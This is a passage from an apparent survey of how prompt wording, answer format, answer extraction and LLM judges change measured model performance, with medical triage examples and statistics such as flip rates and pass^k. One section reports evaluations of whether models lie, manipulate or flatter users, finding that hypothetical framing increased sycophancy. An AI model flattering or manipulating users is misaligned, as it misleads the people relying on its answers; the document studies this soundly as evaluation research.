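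The pass rate changed by an average of about 8 percentage points, in either direction. The change was almost the same for light, moderate and heavy rewrites, which would be surprising if emotional style were the main cause. A separate analysis in the same paper gives average changes of 20 to 24 points for the three model families, and Ma and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. The 8-point average may be smaller because gains and losses can cancel when the rewrites are averaged first.

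Chance also accounts for some of the change. If a model solves a task half the time, its pass rate over 16 attempts will differ from the true rate by about 10 percentage points on average. The paper's measure of stability doesn't subtract the variation expected from chance. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of emotion, because it had no plain rewrite for comparison and each version mixed mood with personality.

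The paper concludes that skill and stability are largely separate, but 14 models are too few to establish this. The correlation between them was −0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.88 to +0.25, which is consistent with a strong tendency for better models to be less stable. The most stable model was also the smallest and had a low pass rate. When a model fails nearly every version of a task, its results can't vary much between versions.

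*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on a range of programming tasks, using a standard prompt and two paraphrases for each task. When the task was to find security flaws, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with one prompt than with another. A company choosing a model from a single-prompt ranking could easily have picked a different one if the prompt had been worded differently.

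This volatility is partly due to the models' scores being close together. In finding security flaws, the third- and thirteenth-place models had average scores only 6.3 points apart, so a modest change in accuracy could move a model many places. Rankings were much steadier for translating code between languages and predicting what a program does, where no model moved more than five places.

Gao and colleagues also put false comments in programs and asked models to predict the output. The comments are a kind of claim-bearing framing because they misdescribe the code without changing what it does. Accuracy fell by 30.5% for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 was unaffected and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 0.5%. Step-by-step reasoning may help a model check a claim against the code, but Qwen3-235B also reasoned before answering and still lost 27.6%.

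### Tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Developers and outside evaluators also use prompts to measure whether a model lies, manipulates or flatters people. If the results depend on arbitrary wording, the same model could look safe in one lab and unsafe in another.

In July 2026, a small team on an AI safety training programme spent five days testing this. They used GPT-4o mini to write 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typing errors to changes of sentiment, and gave them to 14 models. Three evaluations measured honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy. The team expected larger models to be steadier and deeper changes to have larger effects, but found no clear support for either idea. Most variations did not consistently improve or worsen results. The same change could have opposite effects on different models or in different evaluations.

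One exception was presenting a request as hypothetical, which consistently increased sycophancy. The effect was smaller in more capable models, although a few older Llama models account for much of that trend.

The team compared the variations with repeated runs of the original prompts. In the sycophancy evaluation, rewording changed the scores by more than repetition did for almost every model. The pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion, but sycophancy may not be more sensitive to wording. The sycophancy judge scored on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, while the other judges gave only yes or no, which makes small changes harder to detect. Many scores were also close to the minimum or maximum before any rewording.

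The project's largest weakness is that it used only seven base prompts: two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. Running each variation four times on two prompts gives eight yes-or-no results per model, so one changed result moves the score by 12.5 percentage points. The results justify a larger test, but the sample is too small to estimate how much safety scores vary.

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested many more prompts with fewer rewordings to study a tendency they call "protection mode". In a typical question, a healthy dog stands in shallow water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in, and the model must choose which to deal with first. Models often chose the dog, though it was in little danger, while human raters always chose the e-book reader.

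To see whether this depended on phrasing, the researchers had another model paraphrase every question once and two others screen the paraphrases for changes of meaning. Four of the study's nine models answered the 262 accepted paraphrases. The table shows how often each chose the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
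| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

None of these changes is statistically reliable. The intervals for DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi make a shift of more than ten points unlikely, but the data for Jev are still compatible with a drop of 20 points.

A steady average can hide changes on individual questions, as it did when Meincke and colleagues compared polite requests with orders. Such changes would be hard to separate from noise here, because DeepSeek and Kimi each gave inconsistent answers to about 35% of the original questions when asked them four times. The amount of reasoning had a larger effect than the paraphrases. Raising it from the lowest setting to the highest reduced the tendency to choose the person or animal by 7 to 12 points in DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

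The paraphrases also kept the two options in the same order and added no emotional language, so they covered only a narrow range of framings. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* argues that a model can pass this kind of check while its moral position still depends on whether the question is worded positively or negatively. To detect this, an evaluator has to ask both whether an action is acceptable and whether it is unacceptable, and count how often the model says yes to both.

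## How answer format and grading change the measured result

Three steps separate a model's judgement of a case from its score. First, the answer format limits what the model can write, for example to one letter. Then a program or a person extracts the recommendation from the reply. Finally, a grader compares the recommendation with the right answer. For free-text replies, the grader is often an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers.

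Any of these steps can make a model look more or less sensitive to framing than it is. The table applies them to two messages from the woman with asthma, one neutral and one frightened.

| Step | How it can exaggerate sensitivity | How it can hide sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | A tiny change in the model's assessment tips it from "B" to "A" | Both replies are "B", but in free text only one would have listed the warning signs |
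| Extraction | The reply to the frightened message opens with reassurance, and the program misreads it | The program discards replies it cannot read, including those that changed |
| Grading | The judge marks a warm reply more generously than a plain one with the same advice | The judge's errors blur a real difference in accuracy |

### Reading the answer out of the reply

The method used to extract a model's final answer from its reply can change a score far more than adding most emotional sentences to the prompt does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports a test in which the open model Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 GSM8K arithmetic problems once and three programs scored the same replies. Measured accuracy was 90.4% when the program took the last number in each reply and 87.9% when it took the number after a special marker. It was 54.6% when the program searched for phrases such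 as "answer is" or a closing equation, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

The limit on reply length also affects the score. The same model scored 51.6% with a limit of 256 tokens, where 59% of its replies stopped at the limit, and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens. If frightened messages draw longer replies, a limit that suits the neutral baseline could cut off some of the recommendations, and the evaluator would record this as an effect of fear. A program that reads only the first line of each reply would also miss recommendations when a model opens with empathy, as Gemini often did with anxious aneurysm patients.

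Better answer extraction does not always change the conclusions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-matching programs lowered one model's rank by 18 places on multiple-choice tasks. But when *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) rescored Korean-language tests with a better program, the rankings stayed almost the same. An evaluator has to check a sample of replies by hand to find out whether better extraction would change the conclusions.

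### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a scoring error?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity found in earlier research came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by an LLM judge.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, rather than grading a written answer. This can produce a badly wrong score when a template leads the model to begin its reply with something other than an answer option. In one of Verma's tests, a method of this kind gave a model 21% on MMLU, while three other methods gave it 75% to 77%. For the alternative, Hua and colleagues let the models write their answers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each one with the correct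 answer.

The difference was large for Gemma-2, a small open model, on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

The models' ranking also became steadier. The table gives the average correlation between rankings under different templates, where 1 means the order never changes. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

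| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions graded the same under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. With all seven models, the judge's correlation on ARC-Challenge was 0.95. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional program could recognise equivalent forms of an answer and did as well as the judge. So the improvement elsewhere came from replacing a poor scoring method, which doesn't require a language model.

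These results are good evidence that scoring errors inflated the measured sensitivity on ARC-Challenge. They are much weaker evidence for the broader claim that models themselves are fairly robust. On GPQA, the hardest of the multiple-choice sets, Gemma-2 switched between right and wrong answers on 24 of the 50 questions. A single template out of 12 that changed the result was enough to count as a switch, and Gemma-2 was probably guessing on many of these questions. But the models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling explains little of the switching. Many high-stakes cases are also hard, so answers to them may be similarly unstable.

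The templates also varied only the instructions and the layout. Those for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, imitated a crime novel, a game show and a fairy tale, but no template expressed the user's fear or stated a belief about the answer. The study therefore provides no evidence about the effects of tone or of claims included in the prompt.

### An audit that found a fault in its own scoring

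In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found both kinds of sensitivity in the same data. Their audit, first posted in May 2026 and revised in December, covered 15 open models with one to eight billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks under five prompt variants.

One variant asked the model to reason step by step before giving a letter. On ARC-Challenge, this appeared to cut the average accuracy of the five main models from about 80% to 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. But the scoring program marked a reply correct only if it or its last line began with the correct letter. Most replies began with a word like "Let" and ended in a full sentence. Rescoring the same replies by searching for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%.

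This fault could have reversed a conclusion about an individual model. Qwen-2.5-7B was one of the steadiest models on ARC-Challenge, where its best and worst results on the other four variants differed by only 4.8 points. Including the faulty scores from the step-by-step variant would have widened that gap to at least 79 points. When the researchers added "Final answer:" to the model's reasoning and let it write only one letter, it scored 89.6%, which leaves the gap at 4.8 points.

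Moving the instruction away from the text also lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points when models sorted news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. All five main models did worse on both tasks, while the same change had little effect on the two reasoning benchmarks. The drop may be real, but given the ARC-Challenge result, scoring the news and film answers by a second method would help check it. The models may have misclassified the texts, or they may have given the right label in a form that the scoring program did not expect.

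The audit also covered confidence, which a health service might use to decide when to refer a patient to a person. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked each model to state its confidence as a decimal. On film reviews, their program could find a number in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies under one prompt variant, but in at least 94% under three others. The average over the four is about 72%, so reporting only the average would hide the almost complete failure under one variant.

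The definition of confidence can change the result. One common measure uses the probability of the model's chosen answer, and another uses that answer's share of the probability given to all valid answers. For Mistral-7B on one variant of the film task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.89 by the first definition and 0.07 by the second.

### Repeating the ChatGPT Health test in other formats

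The prompts in the ChatGPT Health experiment forced the model to choose a letter and told it to rely only on the message. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such requirements matter. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in the researchers' region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead.

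Their first study used 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time in the exam-style format and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages in free text (p = 0.015). The free-text version also had no system prompt, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap.

A separate test on one asthma case changed only the answer format. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

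Requiring a letter answer did not always make these models less cautious. The effect depended on the rest of the prompt. In a smaller set of runs that also required a letter, all five models chose emergency care every time when the patient described the asthma in a short, informal message. Claude Opus got the structured description right in five out of five runs and a longer patient-style message wrong in five out of five. The system prompt also differed between the structured and patient-style messages, so the wording may not be the only cause.

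The second study tested six models on the baseline versions of the 60 original vignettes. The researchers had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, keeping the facts the same. A physician with emergency experience found that eight of the 60 rewrites had changed the content or the apparent urgency, and the researchers replaced those eight. They then tested each wording with each of two answer formats. The figures are percentages of answers within the range that the original physicians had accepted.

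| | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Patient's wording | 84.4 | 78.7 |

This time free text did slightly worse. The clearest difference is the 5.7-point gap in the bottom row, where the patient's message was identical and only the answer format changed (p = 0.0001). The original prompt's advantage over the patient's wording in free text is smaller and less certain (p = 0.02). The statistical test treats six models' answers to one vignette as independent, which probably makes both p-values too low.

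The two studies used different scenarios, and the first changed several things at once, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But they don't justify a standard correction, such as adding a few points to any multiple-choice score. The effect of answer format varies in direction even within one family of models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 cases to small open models. Answering in free text instead of multiple choice raised accuracy by 17 points for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and lowered it by 10 points for the 12-billion-parameter version. Reassigning the letters among the four options alone raised the smaller model's multiple-choice accuracy from 55% to 70%.

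*ClinEdge* (2026) found similarly mixed results with real patient cases. When seven models answered six scenarios in both formats, 16 of the 42 verdicts changed, ten in favour of free text and six in favour of multiple choice. Six of those ten came from one scenario about the neck.

### Four under-triage rates from the same four vignettes

ChatGPT Health's 52% under-triage rate came from four vignettes about asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. The next table shows how often the six models in the replication recommended the emergency department for these patients. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted the free-text replies to answer letters, and the table gives both counts where they differed.

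| Case | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter | Patient's wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
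| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 21% | 50% |

When the models had to answer with a letter, they failed only on the asthma patient without test results. In free text, they also seemed to miss many of the other cases. But every reply counted as under-triage in the last column had received a C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours".

The scale has no option between C and D, and D means going to the emergency department now. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they often gave this advice a C. About 60% of all free-text replies made the advice depend on something the model did not know, according to a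 keyword search.

The result also depended on the judge. For the original wording in free text, the under-triage rate was 46% based on one judge's letters and 25% based on the other's. An evaluator using only one judge would not have seen this difference.

The replication does not show that the answer format caused ChatGPT Health's failures. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four baseline vignettes, so the 17% should be compared with one in four rather than with the 52%, which also covers versions with other details added. The failure was on the asthma patient with test results. The other six models sent that patient to the emergency department in every run, with the same prompt and the same requirement to answer with a letter, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

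Other people's opinions also had a large effect on one model when the answer format stayed the same. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, each with the original forced-letter prompt. It recommended emergency care in all eight versions without the remark from friends or family, but in only one of the eight with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

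### What the clinician audit found

To check the LLM judges, a physician on the research team labelled 24 free-text replies without seeing the letters the judges had assigned. The researchers deliberately included many replies that the two judges had disagreed on, so the disagreement rate was 11 of 24, compared with 11.5% for replies to the patient-style messages across the whole study. The physician's label matched at least one judge on 14 of the 23 replies compared, and both judges on four.

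The physician then reviewed 15 contested replies and answered two questions about each: what the model had literally recommended, and what the patient should do. The physician agreed with at least one judge about the model's recommendation on all 15 replies, and with both judges on ten. The physician's own answer about what the patient should do fell within the benchmark's accepted range on only six.

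This suggests that much of the disagreement was about medicine rather than about what the replies said. However, the audit relied on one physician, and when two judges disagree, it is easy to agree with at least one of them. The physician also rated 20 of 23 replies as safe, but the sample was too small and selective to estimate how often the advice would be safe in practice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Because the models generated a new response for each format, the design can't show whether they recommended something different in free text or made the same recommendation and received a different score. Parts of the discussion nevertheless describe the letter answers and free-text replies as the same advice, which the data do not establish. The letter-only prompt also forbade explanation, while the original prompt asked for it, and only the free-text replies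 went through LLM judges.

### Errors made by LLM judges

A judge's mistakes affect averages and flip rates in opposite ways. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two numbers: the share of right answers it accepts, q₁, and the share of wrong answers it rejects, q₀. If the model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

If a frightened tone lowers a model's true accuracy from 80% to 60%, a judge that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones will produce scores of 78% and 66%, so a 20-point effect looks like a 12-point one. The judge's errors multiply every such difference by q₁ + q₀ − 1, where q₁ is the share of right answers it accepts and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Here that factor is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6.

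Suppose the model answers both variants of every case correctly, but the judge rejects 10% of right answers at random. The judge will then give the two variants different verdicts in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the measured flip rate will be 18% when the true rate is zero. In practice, the judge would probably repeat some of its mistakes on both variants, which would lower the false flip rate.

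In tests of emotional tone, the tone of the reply may also sway the judge, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls "sentiment bias". If frightened messages receive warmer replies, and warmth leads the judge in this example to accept 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the measured score rises from 78% to 82% although true accuracy is 80% in both conditions.

An evaluator can correct for these errors by having experts grade a sample of the same replies and estimating q₁ and q₀ from that sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that comparisons need human labels, just as single scores do. For a test of tone, the sample should include enough replies for each tone to show whether the judge's error rates differ between tones.

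The size of a judge's errors depends heavily on the task. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 narrow checklist items. Broader judgements are less reliable. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 rated the advice of patient triage tools, and its agreement with clinicians was only about 0.19, where 1 would be perfect. On average, it was also stricter than the clinicians.

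LLM judges can also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed part of a user's last message and tested whether the model's reply showed appropriate uncertainty. Four LLM judges rated 66% to 84% of 50 replies as appropriately uncertain. One independent clinician gave that rating to 52% and the other to 70%, so the judges were clearly more lenient than only the first clinician. The choice of judge also affected which model looked safest. GPT-5.5 lost its apparent lead when Afrasyab excluded the judge made by GPT-5.5's developer.

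An LLM judge is also prompted, so the wording of its instruction can change its verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on the same items with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and repeated each instruction to measure how much verdicts varied without rewording. Rewording changed verdicts more often than repetition did on all four tasks, though the effect was large enough to matter in practice on only two. It was largest when judges rated summaries from one to five. An LLM judge can therefore add prompt sensitivity of its own, even when it removes another source of it, as it did for Hua and colleagues.

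### Fixing or varying the format on purpose

Evaluators should either keep the answer format and grading fixed or vary them deliberately. To measure the effect of tone, they should use the same answer format, length limit, answer-extraction program and judge instructions for the neutral and emotional versions of a prompt. They should also count the replies that the program can't read separately for each tone, because it can fail more often on one tone than another.

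The fixed format should be the one the product will use. Many companies have models reply in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, and this can change which answer they choose. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models to pick a word. Requesting JSON raised the share that gave the most common answer from 41% to 64%. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never chose "cerulean" in ordinary chat and always chose it in JSON. These questions have no right answer, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy, but a test in JSON could still misrepresent how a chat service behaves.

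If a product uses more than one answer format, the evaluator should test every tone in every format. Suppose a fearful tone lowers the rate of emergency recommendations by ten percentage points when the model must answer with a letter and by two points in free text. An evaluator who compared only letter answers to a neutral prompt with free-text answers to a fearful one could not separate the effect of tone from the effect of format.

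Grading is easier to vary than answer format, because the evaluator can save every reply and grade it again with another program, judge or clinician. Since the replies stay the same, any difference in the results must come from the grading.

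## What a single-prompt score leaves out, and what to measure instead

A score of 90% under one prompt measures how well a model does with that wording. It does not show how much accuracy varies between wordings, how low accuracy falls under the worst one, or how many answers change while the average stays the same. It is also weak evidence that the model is better than another model that scored 88%.

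### From one prompt to hundreds

Mizrahi and colleagues ran the first large test of this problem. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty versions by hand, leaving roughly 200 per task. Up to 16 open models then answered 100 questions with each version.

The ranking of the models often depended on the wording. On one task, the model T0pp came first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, the models ranked in largely opposite orders under two of the instructions. These are extreme examples. With 175 instructions there are about 15,000 pairs to choose from, and a score based on 100 questions has a random error of up to five points, so the pair that disagrees most will make the rankings look unstable even if they are fairly stable.

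Agreement across all the instructions is a fairer guide. On a scale where 1 means every instruction gives the same ranking, agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. Faults in the grading may explain part of the disagreement.

Mizrahi and colleagues proposed three scores to replace the single-prompt one:

- Maximum performance is accuracy under the best instruction. It suits a company that writes the instruction itself and can choose the one that works best.
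- Average performance is the mean over all instructions, which they recommend to developers reporting results for a new model.
- The combined score is the maximum multiplied by 1 − (maximum − average), which penalises a model that does well only with the right instruction.

On a rhyming task, the small model Falcon-7B scored at most 0.74 but averaged only 0.17, so its combined score was 0.32.

None of these scores measures how the model performs on the prompt wordings it handles worst. That performance matters most in high-stakes use, because a company that has chosen the best system prompt still can't control how a frightened patient words her message.

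Removing the faulty paraphrases, which made up 10% to 16% of the total, hardly changed how the models ranked on these three scores. An evaluator who only wants to rank models may therefore not need to check every paraphrase. But an evaluator who wants to count changed answers needs to check them all, because a paraphrase that alters the facts can make a correct change of answer look like an error.

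### Estimating accuracy under 100 templates

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing one model with 100 templates would take 1.4 million answers. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a cheaper method called PromptEval. It gives each template i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

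The method has four steps:

1. Run a small sample of template–question pairs, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often.
2. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the right and wrong answers. More elaborate versions also use the text of each template, so that similar templates share information.
3. For each template, combine the observed answers with predicted probabilities for the questions it skipped. The average is the template's estimated accuracy.
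4. Sort the 100 estimates and read off the median, the 5th percentile or any other point.

This saves work because each answer provides information about both a template and a question. Maia Polo and colleagues tested using one to four times as many answers as a single-prompt evaluation, and concluded that twice as many were enough for accurate estimates across 100 templates on MMLU. The median often needed only 200 answers. The extremes needed more, which is a drawback because the researchers suggest using the 5th percentile to estimate how well a consumer product works for people unskilled at writing prompts.

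PromptEval also can't show which answers change. In its formula, a better template improves the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, so it can't represent a wording that helps with one question and hurts with another. Meincke and colleagues found this pattern when they compared polite requests with orders. To detect it, an evaluator has to run the same questions under every variant. PromptEval's results also apply only to the templates in the pool, so a pool of plain instructions provides no information about the effect of fear or anger in a prompt.

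The researchers ran all 100 templates on 15 open models to check their method. Within a single MMLU subject, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically around 10 points. The gap was much smaller across all 57 subjects combined, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. A template that helps in one subject can hurt in another, so a steady overall score can hide large changes in the subject a product depends on.

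### Measures of sensitivity to framing

Suppose an evaluator tests N cases under V variants. Let y(i, v) be 1 if the model gets case i right under variant v and 0 otherwise, and let A(v) be the accuracy under variant v.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Σᵥ A(v) / V | Accuracy under a typical variant |
| Spread | max A(v) − min A(v) | The gap between the best and worst variants |
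| Flip rate | Cases with different answers under two variants / N | How often the framing and chance together change the answer |
| Noise floor | Cases with different answers on two runs of one variant / N | How often chance alone changes the answer |
| Worst-case accuracy | Σᵢ minᵥ y(i, v) / N | The share of cases right under every variant |
| pass^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over cases | The chance that k runs of a case are all right, estimated from n runs of which c were right |

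C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a model gets a case right on five of six runs, its accuracy on that case is 83%, but its pass^4 is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

The spread between the best and worst wordings depends on how many the evaluator tries. If accuracy across wordings follows a bell curve, the expected spread with 100 wordings is about twice that with five. Chance also widens the spread. If a test has 200 cases and a noise floor of 5%, meaning that 5% of answers switch between right and wrong when the same prompt is rerun, ten runs of that prompt would show a spread of about 3.4 points. A similar spread between ten emotional tones would therefore be no evidence that tone matters.

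Researchers also use "flip rate" to mean different things. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that answer questions about images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the yes-or-no answer. By that definition, ten paraphrases that each independently change 5% of answers would give a flip rate of 40%. The test also excludes replies such as "possibly", so it does not count a change from "yes" to "possibly", although that change could matter a great deal to a patient.

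Worst-case accuracy is often much lower than accuracy under the worst variant. If a model scores 95% under each of ten variants but misses a completely different 5% of cases each time, its accuracy under the worst variant is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is 50% because it misses half the cases under at least one variant. Like the spread, worst-case accuracy gets worse as the evaluator adds variants or random variation, so a figure is meaningful only alongside the number of variants and runs.

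No single measure is enough. A system that sends everyone to the emergency department has a flip rate of zero but would often be wrong. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical image model that was right 78.7% of the time even though rewording flipped 74% of its predictions. Further training reduced the flips to 13%. The model had been less certain on the questions whose answers flipped, as expected for borderline cases.

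### The same accuracy with different answers

Suppose a health assistant answers 200 cases in neutral wording and again in distressed wording, and gets 180 right each time.

| | Right when distressed | Wrong when distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Right when neutral | 168 | 12 |
| Wrong when neutral | 12 | 8 |

Accuracy is 90% under both wordings, so the spread is zero. But the assistant got 24 cases, or 12%, right under one wording and wrong under the other. It got only 168 cases right under both, so worst-case accuracy is 84%.

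Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording. If repeating the same prompt switches 5% of cases between right and wrong, framing accounts for about 7 of the 12 percentage points. With only 200 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 2 and 12 points.

If a model answers a case correctly with probability p in neutral wording and q in distressed wording, a neutral run and a distressed run will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two neutral runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two distressed runs with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two noise floors from the first probability leaves (p − q)².

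The evaluator should therefore repeat both wordings, because a distressed prompt can be noisier than a neutral one. The formula also shows that an excess of 7 points could mean that framing completely reversed the result in 7% of cases, or that it moved the chance of a right answer by 50 points in 28% of them.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same kind of check when testing whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. Before comparing two versions of a model, he compares two samples from the same version, and the difference should be close to zero. He also cites a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions in which a version disagreed with itself 2.8% of the time in one measurement and 7.0% in another. Many reported framing effects are about that size, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without a noise floor.

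The check is still necessary at temperature zero, because the remaining variation can change how models rank, according to *MARO* (2026).

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues published in November 2026, combines repeated runs with varied prompts. It has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three close variants, made by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing details of an image. One family asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

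Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models. Their main score estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four runs each, or 16 right answers out of 16. They calculate pass^4 for each question and multiply the four results.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the 16-run score. The last column below shows what the 16-run score would be if errors were independent. At exactly 98% accuracy, for example, it would be 0.98¹⁶, or 72%.

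| Model | Single try | One question, 4 of 4 runs | Whole family, 16 of 16 runs | 16 of 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

The models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent across runs, because the failures clustered on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's score hardly fell when it had to answer a question correctly in all four runs instead of just one, so the model usually got a question right every time or wrong every time.

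Failures clustered much less across the questions in a family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions were unrelated, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had only one problem question. Repeating a single wording would therefore have missed most of the weaknesses that three close variants exposed.

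However, some variants have different answers from the original question, so the benchmark measures consistency on similar tasks as well as sensitivity to wording. Pure paraphrases would probably show more clustering between variants. The variants also did not change the emotional tone, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results do not show how frightened or angry wording affects advice.

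The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones of the same kind, because the researchers kept a question or variant only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it. They note that 16 of the 18 models came out after they finished writing the questions, and that models did about equally well on originals and variants. The similar performance does little to address the problem, because they selected both originals and variants for causing failures.

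No person attempted 16 runs either. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single try, so they might also have scored poorly on the family measure.

A model can have a low 16-run score and still rarely give users wrong answers. Someone who asks once gets a wrong answer at the single-try error rate, which was 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The stricter 16-run score is useful when a task needs many correct steps in a row, or when an evaluator wants to know how many kinds of case have at least one wording that makes the model fail.

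### Whether model A really beats model B

*Brittlebench* (2026) tested models on benchmark questions with typing errors, paraphrases and extra text. According to the summary in *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making such changes, accuracy fell by up to 12%, wording accounted for up to half of the variation in performance, and a single type of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. The last figure probably counts any change in the order of a group of models, because even shuffling the models at random would reverse only half of the pairs on average.

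Other researchers have found much smaller effects. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports that average MMLU accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that changes such as replacing spaces with tabs had only a minor effect. Different kinds of change seemed to act as interchangeable sources of noise.

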